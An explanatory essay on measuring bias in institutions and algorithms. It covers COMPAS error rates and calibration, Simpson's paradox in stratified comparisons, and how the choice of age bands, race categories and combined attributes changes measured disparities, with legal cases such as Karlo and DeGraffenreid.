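# Measuring bias from data: how the choice of groups and Simpson's paradox affect what can be found

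## What a bias measurement compares, and how a comparison can reverse

A measurement of bias compares how an institution or an algorithm treats different groups of people, such as the loans a bank grants to women and to men, or the risk scores a court's software gives to Black and to white defendants. Whoever does the measuring chooses the groups, counts something in each, and turns the counts into rates. A difference between the rates is a disparity. Whether a disparity is also a bias depends on how bias is defined and on which circumstances the comparison holds equal. The choice of circumstances can shrink, enlarge or even reverse a disparity. In a reversal called Simpson's paradox, one group does better overall while the other does better in every part of the data.

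### Outcomes, errors and the treatment of like cases

People who call a process biased may mean that its outcomes are unequal between groups, that its errors are unequal, or that it treats similar cases differently. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Unequal outcomes are the easiest to check. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the decision. If a firm hires 30 of the 100 men who apply and 20 of the 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. Equal selection rates are called statistical parity. Checking for it doesn't require knowing which applicants would have made good employees. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), the measure is widely used, in law and in practice, where no objective record of the right answer exists. Its weakness is that it ignores applicants' suitability,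 so a firm that interviewed the men carefully and picked the women at random could still satisfy it by hiring 30% of each.

Counting an algorithm's errors requires a record of who turned out to have the property it predicts. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the algorithm flags anyway. If 200 released defendants commit no new offence, and the software had marked 50 of them as high-risk, the rate is 25%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the algorithm fails to flag.

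The best-known dispute over such rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Of 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest within two years, 805 had scored above "low", a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 48% of the white defendants had scored "low", compared with 28% of the Black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a processing mistake that had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive rates.

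Defenders of COMPAS replied with a different test, calibration within groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call a score calibrated if people in each group reoffend at the rate it predicts. If 100 women and 40 men receive a predicted risk of 30%, calibration requires that about 30 of the women and 12 of the men reoffend. COMPAS does reasonably well by this standard. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were rearrested at about the same rate. Predictive parity is a coarser check that compares each group's overall rearrest rate among defendants above the cut-off. In ProPublica's own table, that rate was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

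So COMPAS passes one test and fails the other, and this is no accident of Broward County. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Chouldechova points out that the four always satisfy

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the Florida data, the reoffending rate p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, and the gap is due entirely to the difference in p. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores. When scores are calibrated within each group, the groups can have equal average scores among people who reoffend, and equal average scores among those who do not, only if prediction is perfect or both groups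 reoffend at the same rate. The proof applies to estimates made by a human judge as well as those made by a program.

The remaining comparison is between like cases. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turns the old maxim of treating them alike into a formal constraint that similar individuals must receive similar treatment. The constraint depends on a task-specific measure of how similar two individuals are. The paper calls this measure hypothetical, and supplying it is the hard part because somebody has to decide, for example, whether a year out of work makes one loan applicant different from another.

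A model can select two groups at equal rates and still treat them differently. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the effects cancel out. The thesis proposes testing for this by computing how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. The test is strict. A lender that applied the same income rule to everybody would fail it wherever incomes differ between the groups, because the contribution of income would help predict who belongs to which group. Ferrara counts such indirect dependence as unequal treatment, but many people would not.

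A cruder way to compare like with like is to sort the cases into strata, so that the cases in each stratum are alike in some circumstance, and then compare the groups within each stratum. This becomes a problem when the comparisons within strata give a different result from the comparison across all cases.

### How the total and the parts can disagree

Imagine a lender with two branches and 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B.

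| Loans granted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Branch 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Both branches | 74 of 100 (74%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Group A leads overall by 38 percentage points. Group B leads at each branch by 10. There is no mistake in the sums, and the puzzle goes away once one writes each overall rate as a weighted average of the branch rates:

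P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z | A), summing over the branches z.

Here P(Y | A) is the probability that a member of group A gets a loan, P(Y | A, z) is the same probability at branch z, and P(z | A) is the share of group A who apply there. For group A the sum is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. For group B it is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.36. B's approval rate is ten percentage points higher than A's at each branch, but its overall rate is lower because 90% of its applicants go to the branch that rejects most people, compared with 10% of A's.

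If group A kept its own branch rates but had B's spread of applicants over the branches, its overall rate would be 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 26%. The 48-point fall from 74% is due to composition, meaning how a group's members are spread over the strata. B's higher branch rates offset 10 of those points, which leaves the 38-point gap in the table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox broadly, to include any case where dividing the population makes an association appear, disappear or change direction. The lender example shows the strong form, a reversal, in which one group does better overall and the other does better in every stratum. A reversal requires both different weights and strata that differ enough in their rates. If B's rate at its worst branch had been higher than A's rate at its best, no distribution of applicants could have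 put A ahead overall, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the values it averages.

Reversals occur in real data, and the usual example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a less familiar one, taken from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, about Canadian families in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The order reversed because families in both groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived, compared with 6.1% of the English-speaking ones.

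Colin Blyth named the paradox after Edward Simpson in 1972, but statisticians had described the effect much earlier. Karl Pearson noted it in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, treats "illusory association", in which two attributes seem connected only because each is associated with a third. Simpson's short paper followed in 1951. In its medical example, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated and untreated patients recover at the same overall rate of 50%, but treated patients do better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). Combining the groups therefore removes the difference but does not reverse it.

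### Giving both groups the same composition

If unequal weights cause the reversal, giving both groups the same weights should remove it. Suppose half of each group had applied at each branch and the branch rates had stayed the same. Group A's overall rate would be (80 + 20) / 2 = 50% and group B's would be (90 + 30) / 2 = 60%, so group B would lead overall, as it does at each branch. Any weights shared by both groups would give the same 10-point lead, because the gap is 10 points at each branch. When the branch gaps differ, the size of the overall gap depends on the weights chosen.

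The general result is a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Lindley and Novick (1981) and to Mittal (1991): when both groups have the same composition, no reversal can occur. The proof takes one line. With common weights P(z), the overall gap is

P(Y | A) − P(Y | B) = Σ P(z) × [P(Y | A, z) − P(Y | B, z)],

an average of the gaps within the strata, and an average of numbers that are all negative is negative. The theorem gives no protection when the gaps point in different directions. They can then average to nothing, which is cancellation and a separate problem.

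The averaging also does not hold for every measure of a gap. Many regression analyses report odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose each group is split evenly between two strata, and group A succeeds at rates of 90% and 50% while group B succeeds at 50% and 10%. A's odds are nine times B's in each stratum. When the strata are combined, the rates are 70% and 30%, and A's odds are only about 5.4 times B's. So even when two groups have identical composition, combining strata can change the size of the odds ratio, though it cannot reverse a direction that all the strata share.

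Error rates are also averages, so they can differ between groups because the groups contain different mixes of people. Suppose that a court's software correctly sorts defendants into high-risk people, half of whom will reoffend, and low-risk people, a tenth of whom will, and that it flags everyone who is high-risk, regardless of group. Group A has 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk defendants, and group B has 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk. Of the 700 people in A who do not reoffend, 250 are flagged, or 36%. Of the 820 in B, 100 are flagged, or 12%. The software treats defendants with the same risk the same way, and flagged defendants in either group have a 50% chance of reoffending, but the false positive rate is about three times as high in A.

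Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this is to be expected when populations differ, even with unlimited representative data and the best possible model. They recommend reweighting the whole population to match each group on a chosen variable before comparing performance. They caution that, in a case like the court's, a very poor model that ignored group membership would pass this comparison as easily as an excellent one. Passing therefore shows that composition accounts for the gap but doesn't establish whether the model is good.

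Reweighting also depends on choosing the right strata. Malinas (2001), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra*, gives an invented drug trial in which 54% of treated patients and 44% of untreated patients recover. The drug looks harmful for both men and women when the patients are split by sex, but helpful for both young and old when the same patients are split by age. Equalising the weights prevents a reversal under either split, but the two corrected answers contradict each other.

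Only knowledge of causes can settle such a case. A confounder is a common cause of group membership (or whatever else is being compared) and the outcome. One normally holds it equal, because otherwise its effect is mistaken for an effect of the group. A mediator is something that group membership affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Holding it equal removes part of the effect one may want to measure. One cannot tell a confounder from a mediator by the numbers alone. *Causal inference*, a review of a textbook on the subject, describes two versions of a drug study with identical figures. The first divides patients by sex, and the second by whether their blood pressure was high or low after treatment. The drug cannot change a patient's sex but does change blood pressure, so the stratified figures are the right ones to use in the first version and the combined figures in the second.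 In the lender example, the right comparison depends largely on why group B's applicants went to branch 2.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every stratum must contain members of both comparison groups. If nobody from group B had applied at branch 1, group B would have no approval rate there to reweight. The overlap in the table above is thin. Ten people account for half the weight in group B's adjusted rate of 60%, so one more refusal among them would lower that rate to 55%.

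### Three ways bias can escape measurement

The overall rates hide the lender's 10-point gap in favour of B. A hidden disparity is present in the data but missing from the summary, and tabulating the data another way can reveal it. For example, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The results showed no such spillover when pooled over all contexts, but separating them by context showed significant worsening in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Adding more test questions of the same kind would not have revealed this if the results were still pooled in the same way.

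Other quantities are unidentifiable, meaning that they have a true value but no amount of the available kind of data can determine it. The COMPAS figures count arrests, while the court cares about offences. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as false positives may well have reoffended without getting caught. More arrest records would not reveal how many did so in each group, although a different kind of record might. Unmeasured confounders cause the same problem for estimates of cause and effect.

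A question is indeterminate when it has no answer until someone chooses a group, a standard or a meaning of bias. "Is COMPAS biased against Black defendants?" is indeterminate until the asker says whether bias means unequal false positive rates or the same score corresponding to different reoffending rates for Black and white defendants. Both sides of the dispute over COMPAS calculated their figures correctly, and more data would only make those figures more precise. The choice of groups matters as much. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, so a score can mean something different for women and men even when it means nearly the same thing for Black and white defendants.

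## Choosing the groups to compare

An auditor can split the COMPAS records by race, sex, age or number of earlier offences, and the records don't show which split to use. Searching every possible split for the biggest gap doesn't help. For example, ten loan applicants can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. If the bank lends to five of them, one of those ways puts everyone who got a loan in one group and everyone else in the other, with approval rates of 100% and 0%. That is the biggest gap possible, but it only shows who got a loan. The groups have to be based on something other than the outcome, such as age or ancestry. Someone must still decide where one group ends and the next begins, how broad each should be, and who assigns people to them.

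### Where to cut a continuous trait

Age has no natural bands, so studies can divide it differently. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which uses patient records from Stanford, sorts adults into four bands (18–29, 30–44, 45–64 and 65–89). *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) uses records from the same source but has six bands, because it splits both 45–64 and 65–89 in two.

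Dividing a group further matters only if outcomes differ between the parts. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) gives hospital death rates for intensive-care patients in two databases. In MIMIC-III, 5.6% of patients aged 18–29 died, compared with 8.6% of those aged 30–44. A single band for everyone under 45 would show 7.7%, which is too high for the younger group and too low for the older one. In eICU, the rates were 7.3% and 7.4%, so merging the bands would lose little.

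The choice of age cutoff can also affect which group appears disadvantaged. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from people in each decade of life from their twenties to their sixties. It approves 40% of applicants in their twenties or sixties and 60% of the rest. An auditor comparing "younger" with "older" applicants could set the cutoff at 30, 40, 50 or 60.

| Older group starts at | Younger approved | Older approved | Who does better |
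|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 55% | Older, by 15 points |
| 40 | 50% | 53% | Older, by 3 points |
| 50 | 53% | 50% | Younger, by 3 points |
| 60 | 55% | 40% | Younger, by 15 points |

All four rows are correct. A campaigner for young borrowers could quote the first and a campaigner for pensioners the last, while the lender would probably prefer one of the middle two. All four hide that the lender approves the youngest and oldest applicants less often than those in between, which a plot of approval against age would show. But 500 applicants is only about ten for each year of age, so the auditor has to choose how much to smooth the curve. More applicants would allow narrower bands and less smoothing, but would not settle which ages count as "younger" and "older".

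Skin tone raises the same difficulty, though with fewer places to divide the groups. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun, has six types, so there are five places to divide "lighter" from "darker". Imagine a face-recognition program that fails on 1% of faces of each of the five lightest types and on 13% of the darkest. If each type has equal numbers and the three darkest types count as "darker", the error rates are 1% for the lighter group and 5% for the darker. If only the darkest type counts, they are 1% and 13%. The darker group has the higher error rate either way, but the disparity more than doubles with the second division. A company that had promised to keep error rates below 10% in every group would meet that standard only with the first.

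### Coarse and fine categories

For categories such as race, analysts must choose how broad to make each group. American health records often group Indian and Chinese patients together as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients as among Chinese patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested whether such broad labels also hide differences in how well medical risk scores work.

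The researchers used 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of one Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves with a broad label such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian – Chinese". This gave four coarse groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) and 26 fine ones. The researchers examined two scoring rules already in clinical use and three models they trained themselves, one for each of three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and a return visit within 72 hours. They measured false positive rates, false negative rates, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than one without it. AUPRC summarises what share of alarms are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more cases.

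In the study's own models, at least one fine group differed significantly from its coarse group in 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and coarse group, after correction for multiple comparisons. This included all 12 combinations that used the false positive rate. Predictions of all three outcomes were worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding places under "White", than for White patients as a whole. Predictions of hospital admission were worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients.

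Movva and colleagues then compared the spread of performance across the four coarse groups with the average spread across the fine groups within each of them. The spread within coarse groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and performance measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. Performance varies more by chance in small groups, which alone could have produced this result, so the researchers shrank the coarse groups to about the size of the fine ones and repeated the comparison. The spread within coarse groups was still larger for the same nine pairs.

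The comparison, however, weights every group equally, whatever its size. The 779 visits by Cuban patients count as much as the 225,000 visits by patients who described themselves only as White. The record contained only a coarse label for 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients, compared with 39% for Asian patients and 9% for Hispanic patients. Patients who gave no narrower label were put into separate fine groups, which are odd to compare with "Korean" because their members share only an answer on a form. The data also come only from Boston, where Brazilian patients may have little in common with those in Miami.

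Part of the variation has the same innocent explanation as the gap in the court software example, because fine groups differ in how often their members need a hospital bed. Across the 26 groups, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and AUPRC all correlated with how common the outcome was. AUROC also varied but showed no such correlation, so differences in how common the outcome was could not explain all the variation. Movva and colleagues found that the same symptoms and measurements predicted different outcomes in different fine groups. For example, triage nurses rate each arriving patient's urgency from 1 to 5, and in three of the four coarse groups the link between this rating and death or intensive care depended on the patient's fine group, as would happen if nurses judged urgency more accurately for some groups than for others. For two of the three outcomes, performance had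 no significant relation to the number of patients in a group, which is often suspected as the cause when a model does badly for a minority.

The disparities at the Boston hospital were hidden, but tabulating the records by the narrower label revealed them. If a hospital records only "Asian", its Indian and Chinese patients may get predictions of different quality, but the difference is unidentifiable from its records. To find it, the hospital would need to add a column for the narrower label, since another million visits coded the same way would not help. Even the Boston records have no label for Hmong patients, so nobody can use them to find out how the scores perform for that group.

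Researchers who have the finer labels don't always use them. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) uses the MIMIC records to estimate how high a patient's risk of death must be before doctors admit them to intensive care. The estimates are 6.4% for Asian patients and 4.7% for White patients, which suggests that Asian patients have to be sicker to be admitted. The analysis uses four coarse groups and omits Native American patients because there are too few of them and "Other" because it is too vague. Because it puts all Asian patients in one group, it can't show whether the higher threshold applies equally to Chinese and Indian patients.

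"Other" is the coarsest category, and analysts often enlarge it. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* moves any racial group with few recorded outcomes into it, which leaves two groups in the MIMIC-III data, "White" and "Other". In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, 16.3% of the 4,129 MIMIC-III patients under "Other" died in hospital. The rate was 20.3% for the 2,186 whose race was not recorded and 14.0% for the 573 who matched no listed category, which leaves about 11% for the rest. A finding that "other races" die more often than average would therefore mostly describe patients whose race is unknown.

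Finer groups are not always better. Narrow groups are small, so their rates are less certain, and there is no obvious place to stop dividing. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) makes this point about groups that combine several attributes, where a survey with a handful of questions yields over a thousand categories. A single attribute has the same problem, since "Chinese" could be split by province, language or generation since immigration. Sometimes the coarse group is the right one. If a landlord turns away anyone who looks Asian to him, splitting his victims by ancestry only makes the evidence weaker.

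### Who assigns the label

A landlord acts on the ethnicity he perceives, which may differ from what the applicant would write on a form. Suppose that 100 people who identify as Hispanic apply for flats, and the landlord takes 60 of them for Hispanic. He rejects half of those 60 and 30% of everybody else. Grouped by his perception, the rejection rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. Grouped by how the applicants identify, they are 42% and 30%, a gap of 12 points. Both ways of labelling the applicants are accurate records of different facts, but only the landlord's perception affects his decisions.

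If the harm comes from something else, such as family wealth or immigration history, the person's own answer may be the better measure. For this reason, several sociologists whom Movva and colleagues cite want surveys to record perceived race and self-identified race separately. Bailey and others (2013) showed that switching between measures of race can significantly change the size of an estimated income gap. Self-descriptions can also vary. Buyl and De Bie (2022) note in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that people may report their ethnicity differently depending on the time and place, that disability covers very different conditions, and that gender and sexual orientation are private matters that no outsider can measure.

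A program can also assign the label. A lender that has never asked applicants about race can estimate it from their surnames and addresses. The program classes people as Black if their names and neighbourhoods are typical of Black Americans, so it is likely to put a Black applicant from a mostly white suburb in the comparison group. If the lender treats applicants differently because of where they live, the gap between the program's groups will be larger than the gap between groups based on applicants' own answers. The gap will probably be smaller if the lender is instead reacting to how applicants look at the interview.

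### The US standard on race and ethnicity

In the United States, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 largely determines which racial and ethnic groups can be compared in federal data. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues the directive to keep figures on race and ethnicity comparable across agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces its changes. The 1977 version had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and separately divided people into those of Hispanic origin and everyone else. For people of mixed ancestry, it used the category closest to "the individual's recognition in his community", meaning how others in the community saw them. In 1997 OMB gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders a category separate from Asians, and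 made self-identification the preferred method except where an observer's judgement was more practical.

The March 2024 revision merged the two questions into one about "race and/or ethnicity", added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, and made detailed subcategories the default. Before then, the government automatically classed Middle Eastern and North African respondents as White.

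Moving people of Middle Eastern or North African descent from the White category into their own also changes the figures for White applicants. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants recorded as White, 100 of whom are of Middle Eastern or North African descent. It approves 42% of those 100 and 62% of the other 900, so the approval rate for all 1,000 is 60%. If it approves 50% of Black applicants, the gap between Black and White applicants is 10 points under the old categories and 12 under the new ones, even though the lender's decisions are the same. The new category also makes visible a 20-point gap between Middle Eastern or North African applicants and the remaining White applicants.

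Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) attributes the merged question mainly to the many Latinos who had been answering the old race question with "Some other race". Those answers made the racial data imprecise and anti-discrimination law harder to enforce. Some researchers worry that the new form will blur the difference between race and ethnicity and make the statistics on Afro-Latinos less detailed. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 agenda also reported concerns among conservatives that the Biden-era proposals could skew the data to suit progressive aims.

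In late 2026 the 2024 standard is formally in force but largely unused. OMB (2025) confirmed in September 2025 that the revisions still applied, but gave agencies six more months to adopt them, until 28 September 2029. In December New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. OMB (2026) then postponed the deadline for agencies to submit their plans to March 2027. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but the Census Bureau stopped work in May 2026 on a version of its largest survey that included the new question, and its field test for the 2030 census used the 2020 wording.

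In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a rule that may make the dispute moot. It would restrict demographic questions on the census, on the ground that the count should be "colorblind" and undistorted by "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Every census since 1790 has asked about race in some form, although the way the government measures it has changed substantially, as Mandapat (2025) points out in *Counting Race*. The proposal was still pending in November, and Congress has the final authority over the census. The Bureau's argument concerns what a population count needs, but whether the census includes race also matters a good deal for measuring discrimination, because others use census figures as the baseline for judging whether a police force stops, or a firm hires, a disproportionate number of any group.

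### Grounds for choosing

One option is to compare the groups that the law protects. There are strong practical reasons to do so, since members of these groups can sue, and a firm can't be accused of inventing the groups to make itself look good. But a statute that forbids discrimination by race doesn't specify whether Korean and Indian workers belong in one group or two. Legal categories also leave out traits that may matter more. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) divides 3,550 people into two halves, according to whether a classifier performs well or badly for them. In the half where it performs badly, 12% had a college degree, compared with 32% in the other half, and incomes were lower relative to the poverty line. US federal employment law doesn't prohibit discrimination based on poverty or education as such.

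Social salience, a criterion associated with the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, is a broader ground for choosing groups. A group is salient if being seen as a member of it affects how people treat one another across many areas of life. Sex and race qualify in most societies, but being born on an odd-numbered day doesn't, which is why a lender whose approvals happened to favour odd birthdays would strike most people as careless or eccentric rather than bigoted. The criterion also lets the groups vary by place, as they should, since caste is salient in some countries and barely noticed in others. However, it leaves out any group that nobody perceives. A credit model may penalise applicants for a combination of postcode, phone model and hour of application, and the people it turns down will never know that they have anything in common.

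Movva and colleagues attribute to Howell and Emerson the proposal that racial categories should be the ones that best capture observed inequalities in income, housing and health. This is a sensible way to describe a society, but it is circular as a test of whether a gap exists, because the categories were chosen to show large gaps.

A hypothesis about how the harm arises gives the most specific guidance on which groups to compare. If an auditor suspects that triage nurses misjudge patients who describe their pain through an interpreter, the groups to compare are patients with and without an interpreter, whatever their ancestry. If the auditor suspects that a camera underexposes dark skin, measured skin tone is a better basis for the groups than race. The comparison also tests the hypothesis, since there may turn out to be no gap. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think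 of the hypothesis first. Buyl and De Bie report that businesses complain their methods for tackling bias only work on biases they have already foreseen, and quote a technology worker on the alternative: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

A computer search may find groups that nobody thought of. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) use a program that forms every combination of the attributes in a dataset, discards those with too few members, and ranks the rest by "divergence", the group's rate minus the rate for everyone. On the COMPAS data, with only high scores counting as a flag, the false positive rate was 9% overall and 68% for men under 25 with more than three earlier offences. Among white defendants over 45 facing a misdemeanour charge, none of those who went on to reoffend had been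 flagged.

Neither of these striking figures would appear in a table by race and sex, but it isn't clear what they show. Earlier offences are a reason to expect another one, so a good score should take them into account. When Pastor and colleagues divided the 59-point excess among the three attributes, age and earlier offences each accounted for a large and similar share, and being male for only a little. Critics and defenders of COMPAS could disagree about whether this is discrimination against the young or a normal part of risk assessment. The search can't settle that disagreement, because it treats all columns of the data alike.

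The program's results still depend on earlier choices. It can only combine the bands it receives, so if the data divide ages into under 25, 25–45 and over 45, it cannot show that 40-year-olds in particular fare badly. Someone must also choose the minimum group size, which Pastor and colleagues set at about 100 people for COMPAS. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that someone has already divided every attribute into categories and chosen which attributes to protect.

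Even "worst-treated" has more than one meaning. Němeček and colleagues look for the group S that maximises

|P(S | favourable decision) − P(S | unfavourable decision)|,

the difference between its share of the winners and its share of the losers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants succeed. One group has 20 members, and none of them succeeds. Another has 500 members, of whom 225, or 45%, succeed. By divergence the small group is far worse off, at 50 points below the overall rate against 5 for the large one. By the formula above, the small group scores 4 points (0% of the winners, 4% of the losers) and the large one scores 10 (45% and 55%). The first measure asks how badly a member of the group fares, the second how much of the overall imbalance the group accounts for. A search with the second would pass over twenty people who had no chance at all.

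Searching the data for badly served groups is best at generating hypotheses. In the study of 3,550 people, two-thirds of the Black participants fell into the badly served half, compared with 43% of the white participants, so an audit by race would have revealed a disparity. But white participants were still the largest group in that half, at 41.5%, and an audit by race alone would have missed them. Income, schooling or blood pressure (which was also higher in that half) may explain the poor performance, but these hypotheses need testing on fresh data, because a group that a program selected for its poor results will always show poor results in the data used to select it.

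### Age subgroups in court

American courts have had to rule on the same choice. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 or over. Suppose a firm dismisses 40 of its 400 workers under 40, 15 of its 300 workers in their forties, and 45 of its 300 workers aged 50 or over. It has dismissed 10% of the workers under 40 and 10% of those aged 40 or over, so comparing these two groups shows no difference. But it has dismissed 15% of those aged 50 or over, three times the rate for those in their forties. The legal question is whether the workers aged 50 or over may sue as a group.

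A federal appeals court in New York rejected subgroups of this kind in *Lowe v. Commack Union Free School District* (1989), but another in Philadelphia allowed them in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017). Claims based on such subgroups are brought under disparate impact law, which can make a practice unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others, whatever the employer intended.

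The argument for allowing subgroups is that comparing all workers over 40 together lets an employer use good treatment of some older workers to offset bad treatment of others. Treating 42-year-olds well does not help a 58-year-old who loses her job because of her age. The argument against is that plaintiffs would choose groups to fit the data. Anyone dismissed at 52 can propose a group that starts at 52, so an employer that had checked its figures for workers over 40 could still face a claim based on any of two dozen other starting ages.

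The fear has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a firm has six workers, aged 41, 46, 51, 56, 61 and 66, and dismisses two of them by a fair lottery. There are 15 possible pairs. If the three oldest must be compared with the three youngest, the older group has the higher dismissal rate in 3 of the 15 cases. If the plaintiffs may choose the older group's starting age after the dismissals, they can find one that gives the older group the higher rate in 12 of the 15. Larger workforces and tests of statistical significance eliminate most such chance findings, but each additional starting age they can try makes one more likely.

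The problem in the example is that the line was chosen after seeing the result, not that it was drawn at 50. People often call any age limit arbitrary, which can mean two things. The limit may have no reason behind it that relates to how the employer treated anyone, as when a plaintiff picks 52 because the figures look worst there. Or it may be conventional, in that 49 or 51 would have worked as well, but there are good reasons to fix some line and keep to it. The statutory age of 40 is conventional, and so are the categories of Directive No. 15, whose main merit is that everyone uses the same ones. A group of workers over 50 can be just as legitimate if there is a reason for the line apart from the dismissals, such as pensions that become more expensive for the firm at that age, or a custom of reporting ages by decade. An employer can check such groups beforehand, and a court can correct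 for their number. For these reasons, the position in *Karlo* is the stronger one, provided that judges insist on a reason for the line.

Moving the line between two groups can change the result of a legal test from pass to fail, because these tests tend to use thresholds. Wu and colleagues describe a common one, under which there is disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's success rate is no more than 80% of the other group's. The lender in the table of age bands would fail that test with the line at 30 or 60, where the ratio is 73%, and pass it easily at 40 or 50.

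In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers could still bring their own suits, but they need figures to do so. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal to end the reports on race and sex that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which cover roughly 50 million workers.

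## Combining attributes such as race and sex

An employer can pass an audit that compares women with men and another that compares Black applicants with white ones, yet still treat Black women worse than anyone else, because each audit averages their results with those of people who fare better. Testing each combination of attributes solves this problem but creates many more groups. Five attributes with two values each give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

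### The General Motors case

In 1976 a federal judge in St. Louis had to decide whether Black women could sue an employer for discrimination against Black women specifically, or only for discrimination against women or against Black people. Five women who had lost their jobs at a General Motors plant objected to its rule of laying off the newest workers first. They argued that the rule continued the effects of past discrimination, because the plant had hired hardly any Black women until shortly before the layoffs.

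The facts in the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, were largely undisputed. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired six more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. The layoffs of January 1974 cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and included every Black woman at the plant except the janitor.

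The judge looked at sex and race one at a time. He found no sex discrimination that the layoff rule could perpetuate, because the plant had hired women for years, all of them white. He thought the race claim belonged with another lawsuit against the company. He refused to consider the two together, saying this would create a "super-remedy" and open a Pandora's box of new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds after two new Supreme Court decisions.

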